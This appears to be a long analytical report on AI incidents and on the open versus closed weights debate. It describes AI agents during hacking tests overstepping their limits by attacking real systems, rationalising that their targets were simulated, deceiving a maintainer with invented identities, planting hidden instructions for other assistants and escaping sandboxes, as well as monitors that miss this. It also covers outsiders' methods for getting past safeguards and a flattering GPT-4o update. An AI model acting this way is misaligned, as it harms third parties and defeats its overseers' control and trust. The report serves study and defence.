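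The damage was limited partly because few people outside the exercise had any reason to install a package with that name, but Mythos 5 did not choose the name to protect anyone. When it met PyPI's protection against bots, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", and then that publishing the package there would be a real attack and not acceptable. It dropped that conclusion within the same step, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, which it took as a sign that the setting was staged.

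### How long the incidents went unnoticed

None of the victims that Anthropic contacted before its July report had noticed anything. Anthropic had not noticed either, although it had the transcripts all along. Its July search used AI agents to review about 141,000 test runs in which the company thought a model might have got online, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They included the January incident, which had happened about seven months earlier.

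Anthropic then ran a much broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these more closely and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious.

The search caught all four known cases, which is some evidence that it works. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the reasoning that led the model astray can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran a monitor built on Opus 4.8 on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its targets as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor the actions without those explanations, it flagged about 50%.

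In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents described their plans so openly that reading their reasoning would probably have exposed them. The same check could have failed with Mythos 5, because a reader who trusted its written reasoning would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been misled. They had been instructed to attack something and told in the prompt that nothing they could reach was real. Anthropic also contrasted its case favourably with OpenAI's, and noted that its own newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target.

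By August 31 Anthropic was describing the incidents as both a security failure and an alignment failure. In its full assessment of September 9, it identified the problems as biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

The change of view rests mainly on experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. In one, Anthropic took each result the model had received from the outside world and showed it, without context, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the same of 1% of them. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but something about being in the middle of the task interfered.

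Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the PyPI plan, the model usually answered that they might. A couple of hundred steps later it rarely gave that answer, and by the time it published the package it almost never did, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

Perhaps the most damaging result came from reruns that started when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan and added signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but made no clear difference to what it did next. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated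 registry to use instead.

A reminder of the rules stopped the behaviour 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it has already read.

The evidence against the other models is weaker. Opus 4.7 seems to have been careless about permission more than dishonest about whether the site was real. When Anthropic added a notice to the real company's site saying that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model touched the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read the site. An explicit note from the operator stopped the access completely. The research prototype gave up every time Anthropic offered it a working way to abandon the task soon after its target went down. The early Opus 4.6 had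 tried to quit eight times. Better instructions and a working way to quit might well have been enough for these three models, so the July verdict was not entirely wrong.

Anthropic was wrong, though, to treat the prototype's decision to stop as a sign that newer models behave better. When it reran the model from the same point, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts.

Anthropic is investigating its own product, which is a reason for caution. But the September findings are worse for the company than the July ones, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check the findings.

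### A training decision that made Mythos 5 worse

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but it did find a decision that it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included some early exercises meant to teach the model to accept failure, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it gave up honestly. The other left these out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

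The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more pleasant to use, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

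The company had some reason for its choice at the time, since weak evidence suggested that the exercises made models put in less effort. The choice is still a clear example of first-party risk, because the developer accepted slightly lower measured alignment in exchange for usability, and some of the resulting harm fell on strangers before most customers were involved.

### Would newer models do the same?

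Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In the main simulation, models could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In a separate test, it gave models ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

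| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag test | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is a clear outlier in the first test. Anthropic also describes it as the worst offender for leaving sandboxes, but Sonnet 4.6 tried more often, according to the company's figures. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, at roughly 30%, avoid severe harm better than Mythos 5 but no better than several older models.

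Anthropic rightly advises caution about the percentages, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real work presents a model with an impossible task and unclear limits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only after saying that their surroundings were fake, and in these tests they were right. Such behaviour would be harmless if it occurred only in simulations, but Mythos 5 had said the same thing about its surroundings on the real internet.

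Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried it out. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that reward cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The tasks came from 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This is fairly close to the comparison missing from OpenAI's account of its own incident. The result makes it more plausible that faulty rewards contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, although the simulated attack was much easier and the model came from another company.

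### Which safeguards would have worked

The classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic sells to the public, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. They reacted almost immediately because the opening instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic tested them on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session.

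This is good evidence that a customer would struggle to repeat the attacks through Fable 5. But its classifiers, like OpenAI's, would also have stopped the test itself, since they flagged many steps before the models reached the internet.

Anthropic says Mythos 5 also runs without these safeguards for the partners who have access to it, so the version that misbehaved in the test was similar to the one they use. Anthropic relies on choosing those partners carefully, and in August it said it was still preparing rules for them.

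The "auto mode" classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was designed for a different purpose and did less well. It checks an agent's proposed actions for danger. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, probably enough to stop both models. It would have denied only 7% of the research prototype's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise. Anthropic says that new monitors, built after the incidents to catch sandbox escapes, reliably detect all of this behaviour.

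### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. Unlike in Anthropic's incident, the testers had connected the models to the internet on purpose, because they wanted to measure what a model could do with a human attacker's resources and the agents needed to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers, as a trusted tester may do.

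AISI ran one kind of challenge 122 times across seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

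In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. One agent left notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

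The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team spotted the activity on July 28 because the agent was using Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. This response was much faster than OpenAI's, but the activity had begun on July 25. The alert came from general network monitoring, and nobody was watching the tests as they ran.

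AISI's case makes it harder to blame Anthropic's incidents on a false statement about internet access. Faulty instructions did contribute, since in a number of runs they made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the notes that Mythos 5 used to track its work, as they stood just before it submitted the malicious code, to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model carry on in a simulation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. After 16 edits, it still attacked every time. When the researchers added a section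 headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

This looks worse than Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line was enough to stop the PyPI upload. The momentum effect might explain some of the difference, because Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model saw, while AISI put its evidence in notes about earlier work.

The gap between answers and actions appeared in models from more than one company. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, and six of them, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would hurt real people. All seven were continuing work that Mythos 5 had begun, which may have made them more likely to go along with it. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also showed more signs of suspecting an alignment test, which may partly explain its good behaviour.

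### Meta, Google and METR's list of 44

Two more developers confirmed similar incidents in the following weeks. In August, CNN reported that one of Meta's models had entered another company's systems (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

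Meta's case is especially relevant to the debate over open and closed weights because Meta has a record of publishing model weights, and its model also reached real systems during testing.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, some agents escaped from sandboxes or gave themselves extra access, while others invented results or tried to cover their tracks. The incidents came from a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study assessed the risk between February 16 and March 16, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of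 unpublished information.

The list shows that four companies had evidence of agents ignoring limits months before agents attacked Hugging Face. The number 44 is not a rate, and it probably reflects how hard each company looks for bad behaviour as well as how often it happens. Not all the incidents are comparable to a break-in, since the list also includes a coding agent faking a test result.

METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The terms look better than those at OpenAI, because METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees are allowed to share confidential information. The first phase was to last eight weeks from about early September. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings, so the alignment assessment still relies on Anthropic's own work and, for the related incident, AISI's.

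METR's later work on Anthropic shows how much outside scrutiny can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

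### A problem of testing

In the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, testers turned off classifiers and gave a model a hard or impossible task and many hours to work on it. The model had some route to the internet, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop it in time. These are all choices about how to run a test. A developer of open-weight models arguably has even more need to test with the safeguards off, since people who download the model can remove them.

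Publishing the models' weights would not have prevented these incidents, just as it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Irregular's misconfigured network would have let any model reach real systems. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves well.

The incidents also provide some evidence against the claim that outsiders need weights to find a model's flaws. Anthropic's checks before release missed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, while AISI, an outside tester, ran into the problem within days using access that the developer had granted. Anthropic did use its access to the weights to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it doubted its own story without saying so. The results were suggestive but weak, and the company treats them as inconclusive. The most convincing experiments involved editing a transcript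 and running the model again, which an outsider can do with broad enough hosted access, though the developer decides who gets it.

If the weights of Mythos 5 had been published, criminals could then have run it without classifiers, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The summer's incidents suggest that accidents would also be a risk. Many students and security researchers practise on capture-the-flag exercises, and some of them would connect a persistent agent to a badly sealed network, since even Irregular and a government institute have made this kind of mistake.

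A developer that keeps the weights can at least set conditions for testing. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the sandbox offline by default, check that it is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model plainly what it may not touch, and have a monitor that can end the run. Anthropic can refuse access to testers who won't comply, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only advise them.

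This advantage depends on the developer using it. Anthropic had the same power over its testers in January, and admits that its security work that spring overlooked outside evaluations. But because the tests ran through its own systems, it still had the transcripts when it eventually searched them, and could tell the victims what had happened. If a copy of a model downloaded by a stranger had uploaded the same package to PyPI, there might have been no record to search.

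## Recorded misuse by outsiders, through closed services and with open weights

Closed weights are mainly supposed to reduce deliberate misuse by outsiders, rather than accidents like those of the summer. Anthropic has published enough detailed cases to check how well its own screening, monitoring and bans have worked. There is much less evidence on open-weight models, partly because nobody keeps logs of what other people do with a model on their own computers.

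### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

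The attackers had built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of Claude. One copy might scan a network while another tested stolen passwords. The tools were mostly standard open-source programs for security testing. A person chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attacking, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

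Claude's training should have made it refuse. The attackers got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Each job looked harmless by itself, since security firms routinely scan networks and check passwords. The provider eventually detected the sustained activity, which fits the claim that providers can spot patterns across requests that seem innocent individually. But by then the group had broken into some of its targets.

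Anthropic has not said when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the group went unnoticed. Over a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and the authorities. The bans could not undo the intrusions, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. The warnings probably helped the victims more than the bans did, and Anthropic could send them only because it had the records.

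Outside experts doubted parts of this account. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers should get 90% of what they want from models that obstruct and mislead everyone else. Anthropic also declined to name the targets, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*, so the account is hard to confirm independently.

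The estimate of 80 to 90% drew the most criticism. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the campaign looked more like advanced automation under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also suspected exaggeration, but found some details credible, such as the splitting of tasks and the low success rate. Both spoke to Live Science for *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

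Anthropic's own findings partly support the sceptics. Claude often overstated its results and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check what it told them. It is also unclear how to measure Claude's share of the tactical work. Counting actions will always give the model a larger share, because it may act thousands of times for each decision a person makes.

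The exact percentage matters little for the argument about weights. Most of these critics disputed how autonomous the attack was, not whether it happened.

The group's choice of model is more relevant because it offers some evidence about marginal risk. A state-backed group could have run the best open-weight models of 2025 in private, but it used an American service that monitored it. Perhaps Claude was more convenient. If it was also better at the work, publishing its weights would have given the group something it couldn't get elsewhere.

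### A month of hacking on stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking hacker with political aims targeted European political parties, media organisations, think-tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets.

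The stolen data included databases of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors. The hacker then used AI to build a search engine, filled it with tens of millions of rows from these and earlier breaches, and put it on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

This campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and companies sometimes leave keys in software they publish. The hacker wrote a scanner to find and test exposed keys, then rotated among the ones that worked. The malicious requests arrived mixed with the real customers' traffic.

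Account checks did little here because the accounts belonged to real customers. The model's refusals and the classifiers also failed, since Claude helped the hacker develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaign but does not explain how it detected the hacker. Disabling a stolen key probably achieves less than banning someone who had to prove their identity, because a hacker with a working scanner can look for another key.

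Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, similarly took an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. Another criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but failed every time.

Hackers probably make all this effort partly because they badly want closed models and find open ones inadequate, especially the criminal who wanted the unreleased model. But a stolen key also provides free computing. A large open-weight model is free to download but expensive to run, so a hacker might prefer a stolen key even if the two models were equally good.

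### A banned platform that came back within days

OpenAI described the state-backed hackers it had banned but did not say what they did next. Anthropic's biology cases partly show what a different kind of user did in that situation.

In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that might make it spread more easily or evade immunity. A military institute was going to host the work. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and notes that similar research can help with vaccines and treatments.

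Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised its location by sending traffic through the United States and hid the content of requests by using a service that kept no record of them. It used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partners that retained no data. The operator also changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

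The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the original request. The bans were much less effective, and Claude later gave the chikungunya project some editorial help. The case also points to a weakness in the claim that a provider can monitor its users, because a provider that lets some customers opt out of data retention gives up much of what it could learn from hosting the model.

Screening also limited the help Claude gave a researcher who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic judged that these weaker models had provided mainly clerical help. The screening was only a partial success, because the researcher still got help with the planning.

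### What a ban cannot take back

Some users get what they need before the provider catches them. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the component that writes dossiers on people's phone numbers.

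The finished platform runs on the client's own computers and uses a local language model, presumably an open-weight one, to write the dossiers. Anthropic banned the account but concedes that this stopped only the consultant's design and programming work. The safeguards did not catch the project until the platform no longer needed Claude. A group developing guided weapons in Yemen had likewise built an offline simulation toolkit before Anthropic banned the group.

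Splitting up tasks still worked in 2026, as it had for the spies in September 2025. When an Iranian hacker openly asked for help with malicious software, Claude refused nine times out of ten. It refused less often when the hacker broke the work into ordinary-looking programming jobs and spread them over many short sessions. The hacker used this method to build phishing pages and a program that recorded victims' keystrokes.

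Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. The company credits stronger safeguards, at least for hacking. That may well be right, but Mythos was available only to selected partners, and the report would not include undetected misuse. Anthropic also selected the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often the safeguards fail.

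### How a closed model's abilities leak out

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can also distil a closed model through hosted access, by sending it a huge number of requests and training its own model to imitate the answers. The original weights never leave the provider, but some of the model's abilities end up in the competitor's model, and if the competitor publishes its weights, anyone can download them.

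Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In June it told two US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported. By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers.

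| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. Alibaba's total is about five times the one in the June letter, although the two periods overlap. Either the campaign grew sharply in the summer or Anthropic had missed much of it in June.

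The labs mostly wanted Claude's chain of thought, which is more useful for training than the final answer. Anthropic tries to hide the raw version from customers. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, then opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

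Both companies also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and kept the exchanges for training. Banning accounts slowed these campaigns at best. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic's experiments suggest that such training works even with fewer exchanges than these labs collected. They also suggest a distilled model can help people acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The safeguards around Claude do not carry over to the distilled model.

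It is much harder to say how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, because some of the traffic served customers and Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected. These labs also do plenty of their own research. Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence, but outsiders can't inspect the account data behind that judgment.

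Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well an AI company preparing for an IPO can defend its lead against such copying, and notes that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Fortune (2026) discussed the complaint alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The comparison is a fair point about who is entitled to complain, but it has no bearing on whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

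If Anthropic is broadly right, selling access to a model already gives outsiders part of what they would get from its published weights. Someone estimating the marginal risk of release should therefore not assume that a closed model's capabilities can't be copied. But distillation takes time and money, and the copy may be worse than the original, so keeping the weights closed can still delay the spread of those capabilities to some extent.

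A provider can also make copying harder. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

### Attacks with open-weight models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found a malicious program called LAMEHUG in phishing emails to government officials. The program contained fixed, plain-language descriptions of what the attackers wanted to do. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it sent these to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. The commands gathered information about the victim's computer and copied files.

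MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) describes the LAMEHUG malware as the first known to build a language model directly into an attack. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russia, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*.

Although Qwen's weights are public, LAMEHUG sent its requests to Hugging Face's API instead of to a copy run by the attackers. Hugging Face could therefore have blocked the requests, much as OpenAI or Anthropic could block a customer. The requests were also visible to the victims. Splunk's *Analytics Story* notes that such traffic is abnormal in most company networks, so defenders can look for it.

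The model may not have contributed much either. Because the descriptions were fixed, the attackers could have written the commands themselves and put them in the program. They may have been experimenting, or hoping that new commands would get past security software that looks for familiar ones.

On July 30, 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described a more ambitious campaign by a Chinese-speaking hacker who mainly used DeepSeek. The hacker ran the model through Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model carry out long tasks. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that after a single instruction sent over Telegram, the agent compared security flaws by severity and by how widely people used the affected software, then chose what to attack.

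The agent was less successful at breaking in. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) counts three compromised systems among 460 targets, a success rate below 1%, and attributes all three to the agent. But Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the targets' security settings stopped the fully automated attacks. It says the hacker stole data from three organisations by hand and ran commands on eleven more. An attempt to use DeepSeek against Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, also failed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

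The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to break into a third of the targets. That doesn't prove Claude was the better hacking tool, because the hacktivist spent a month on chosen organisations while the other attacker scanned widely for easy victims.

It is also unclear whether safeguards on closed models pushed this hacker towards DeepSeek. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) says Western platforms refused the offensive tasks. But the hacker had also set up four other Chinese models, and used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex only lightly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reported that Unit 42 thought this looked like someone comparing products.

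Researchers learned all this because the agent mistakenly started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed the hacker's scripts, session logs and API keys to the internet. The keys suggest the hacker was using at least some hosted services. If DeepSeek's own servers were running the model, the company could have closed the account, and open weights made no practical difference to this attack. But the hacker could have moved to a private copy after a ban.

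Broader claims about open-weight misuse are harder to check. In August 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, including DeepSeek and other open models, for routine work (NDTV, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). The researchers could not always tell which model a group was using (OODA Loop, *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*), and the increase might also have other causes.

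Laboratory prototypes don't belong in a count of attacks because they have no victims, even though they can show that an attack is possible. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* treats PromptLock, an early example of ransomware with a language model inside it, as a proof of concept. A high score on a hacking test, whether by DeepSeek's R1 or one of Z.ai's GLM models, should be left out for the same reason.

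*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, a criminal hacking product designed to run on private infrastructure, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025. Its appearance is evidence that sellers expect demand. SentinelOne also reports that criminals are increasingly interested in local models, because these have fewer guardrails and send little or no data to a provider. Neither source ties this interest to particular victims.

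The surveillance platform in Mali is the clearest example of local model use in these cases. A Chinese military researcher also ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. Anthropic found out about both cases because the people involved also used its closed model. If they had used only local models, these cases would probably be missing from the public record.

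### Why counting cases is misleading

Far more published cases of hacking and other misuse of language models involve closed models than open ones. This doesn't show that closed models are more dangerous, because misuse of open models is harder to detect. Anthropic has a team that searches its records for misuse and publishes what it finds. De Gregorio explains that someone who runs a model locally bypasses this kind of monitoring and can switch off any watermark that would help investigators trace the output.

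Suppose people misuse closed and open-weight models 100 times each in one year, and investigators detect 60 of the closed-model cases and five of the open-weight ones. In the public record, closed models will look twelve times as prone to misuse, although the true numbers are equal.

Dividing each count by its detection rate would correct for this, but nobody knows the rates. For example, 60 known cases at a 60% detection rate and 5 at a 5% rate would both imply 100 real cases. If investigators detect between 1% and 20% of open-weight misuse, five known cases could mean anything from 25 to 500 real ones. The detection rate for closed models is also uncertain, because providers can't count the misuse they miss, and people who use stolen keys or services that retain no data are trying to avoid detection.

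Trends in recorded misuse can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people misusing closed models switch to open-weight ones the following year. Investigators then find 36 of the remaining 60 closed cases and seven of the 140 open ones. The recorded total falls by about a third, from 65 to 43, even though just as many people are misusing models.

This kind of switch is quite plausible. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. This is an untested judgment about one case. But if ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models, better safeguards may reduce misuse of a provider's own service without much changing the number of victims.

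Investigators could make a better comparison by taking a sample of break-ins and trying to establish which model, if any, the attackers used. Open and closed models would then have a more equal chance of being found, although TeamT5's difficulty in identifying models suggests that many cases would remain unresolved. Attackers' own servers are another good source, but the ones researchers can access will mostly belong to careless attackers.

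## Withdrawing a hosted model: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Besides banning individual users, a provider can correct or withdraw a hosted model for everyone, which is arguably the strongest advantage of closed weights. OpenAI reversed a faulty update to ChatGPT in April 2025, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models in June 2026 because of a US government order.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

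On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users whether or not this was good for them. It praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check.

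The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

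OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quoted chief executive Sam Altman as saying on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, though presumably not all of them used it during those days.

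If GPT-4o's weights had been public, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version, but some people would have kept the flattering one. Test users liked that version so much that people might well have kept it by choice, and those it harmed most might have been among them. So hosting gave OpenAI an advantage here.

Hosting is also why the fault reached so many people at once. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Someone who runs a downloaded model keeps the old version until they decide to replace it.

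### The order of June 12, 2026

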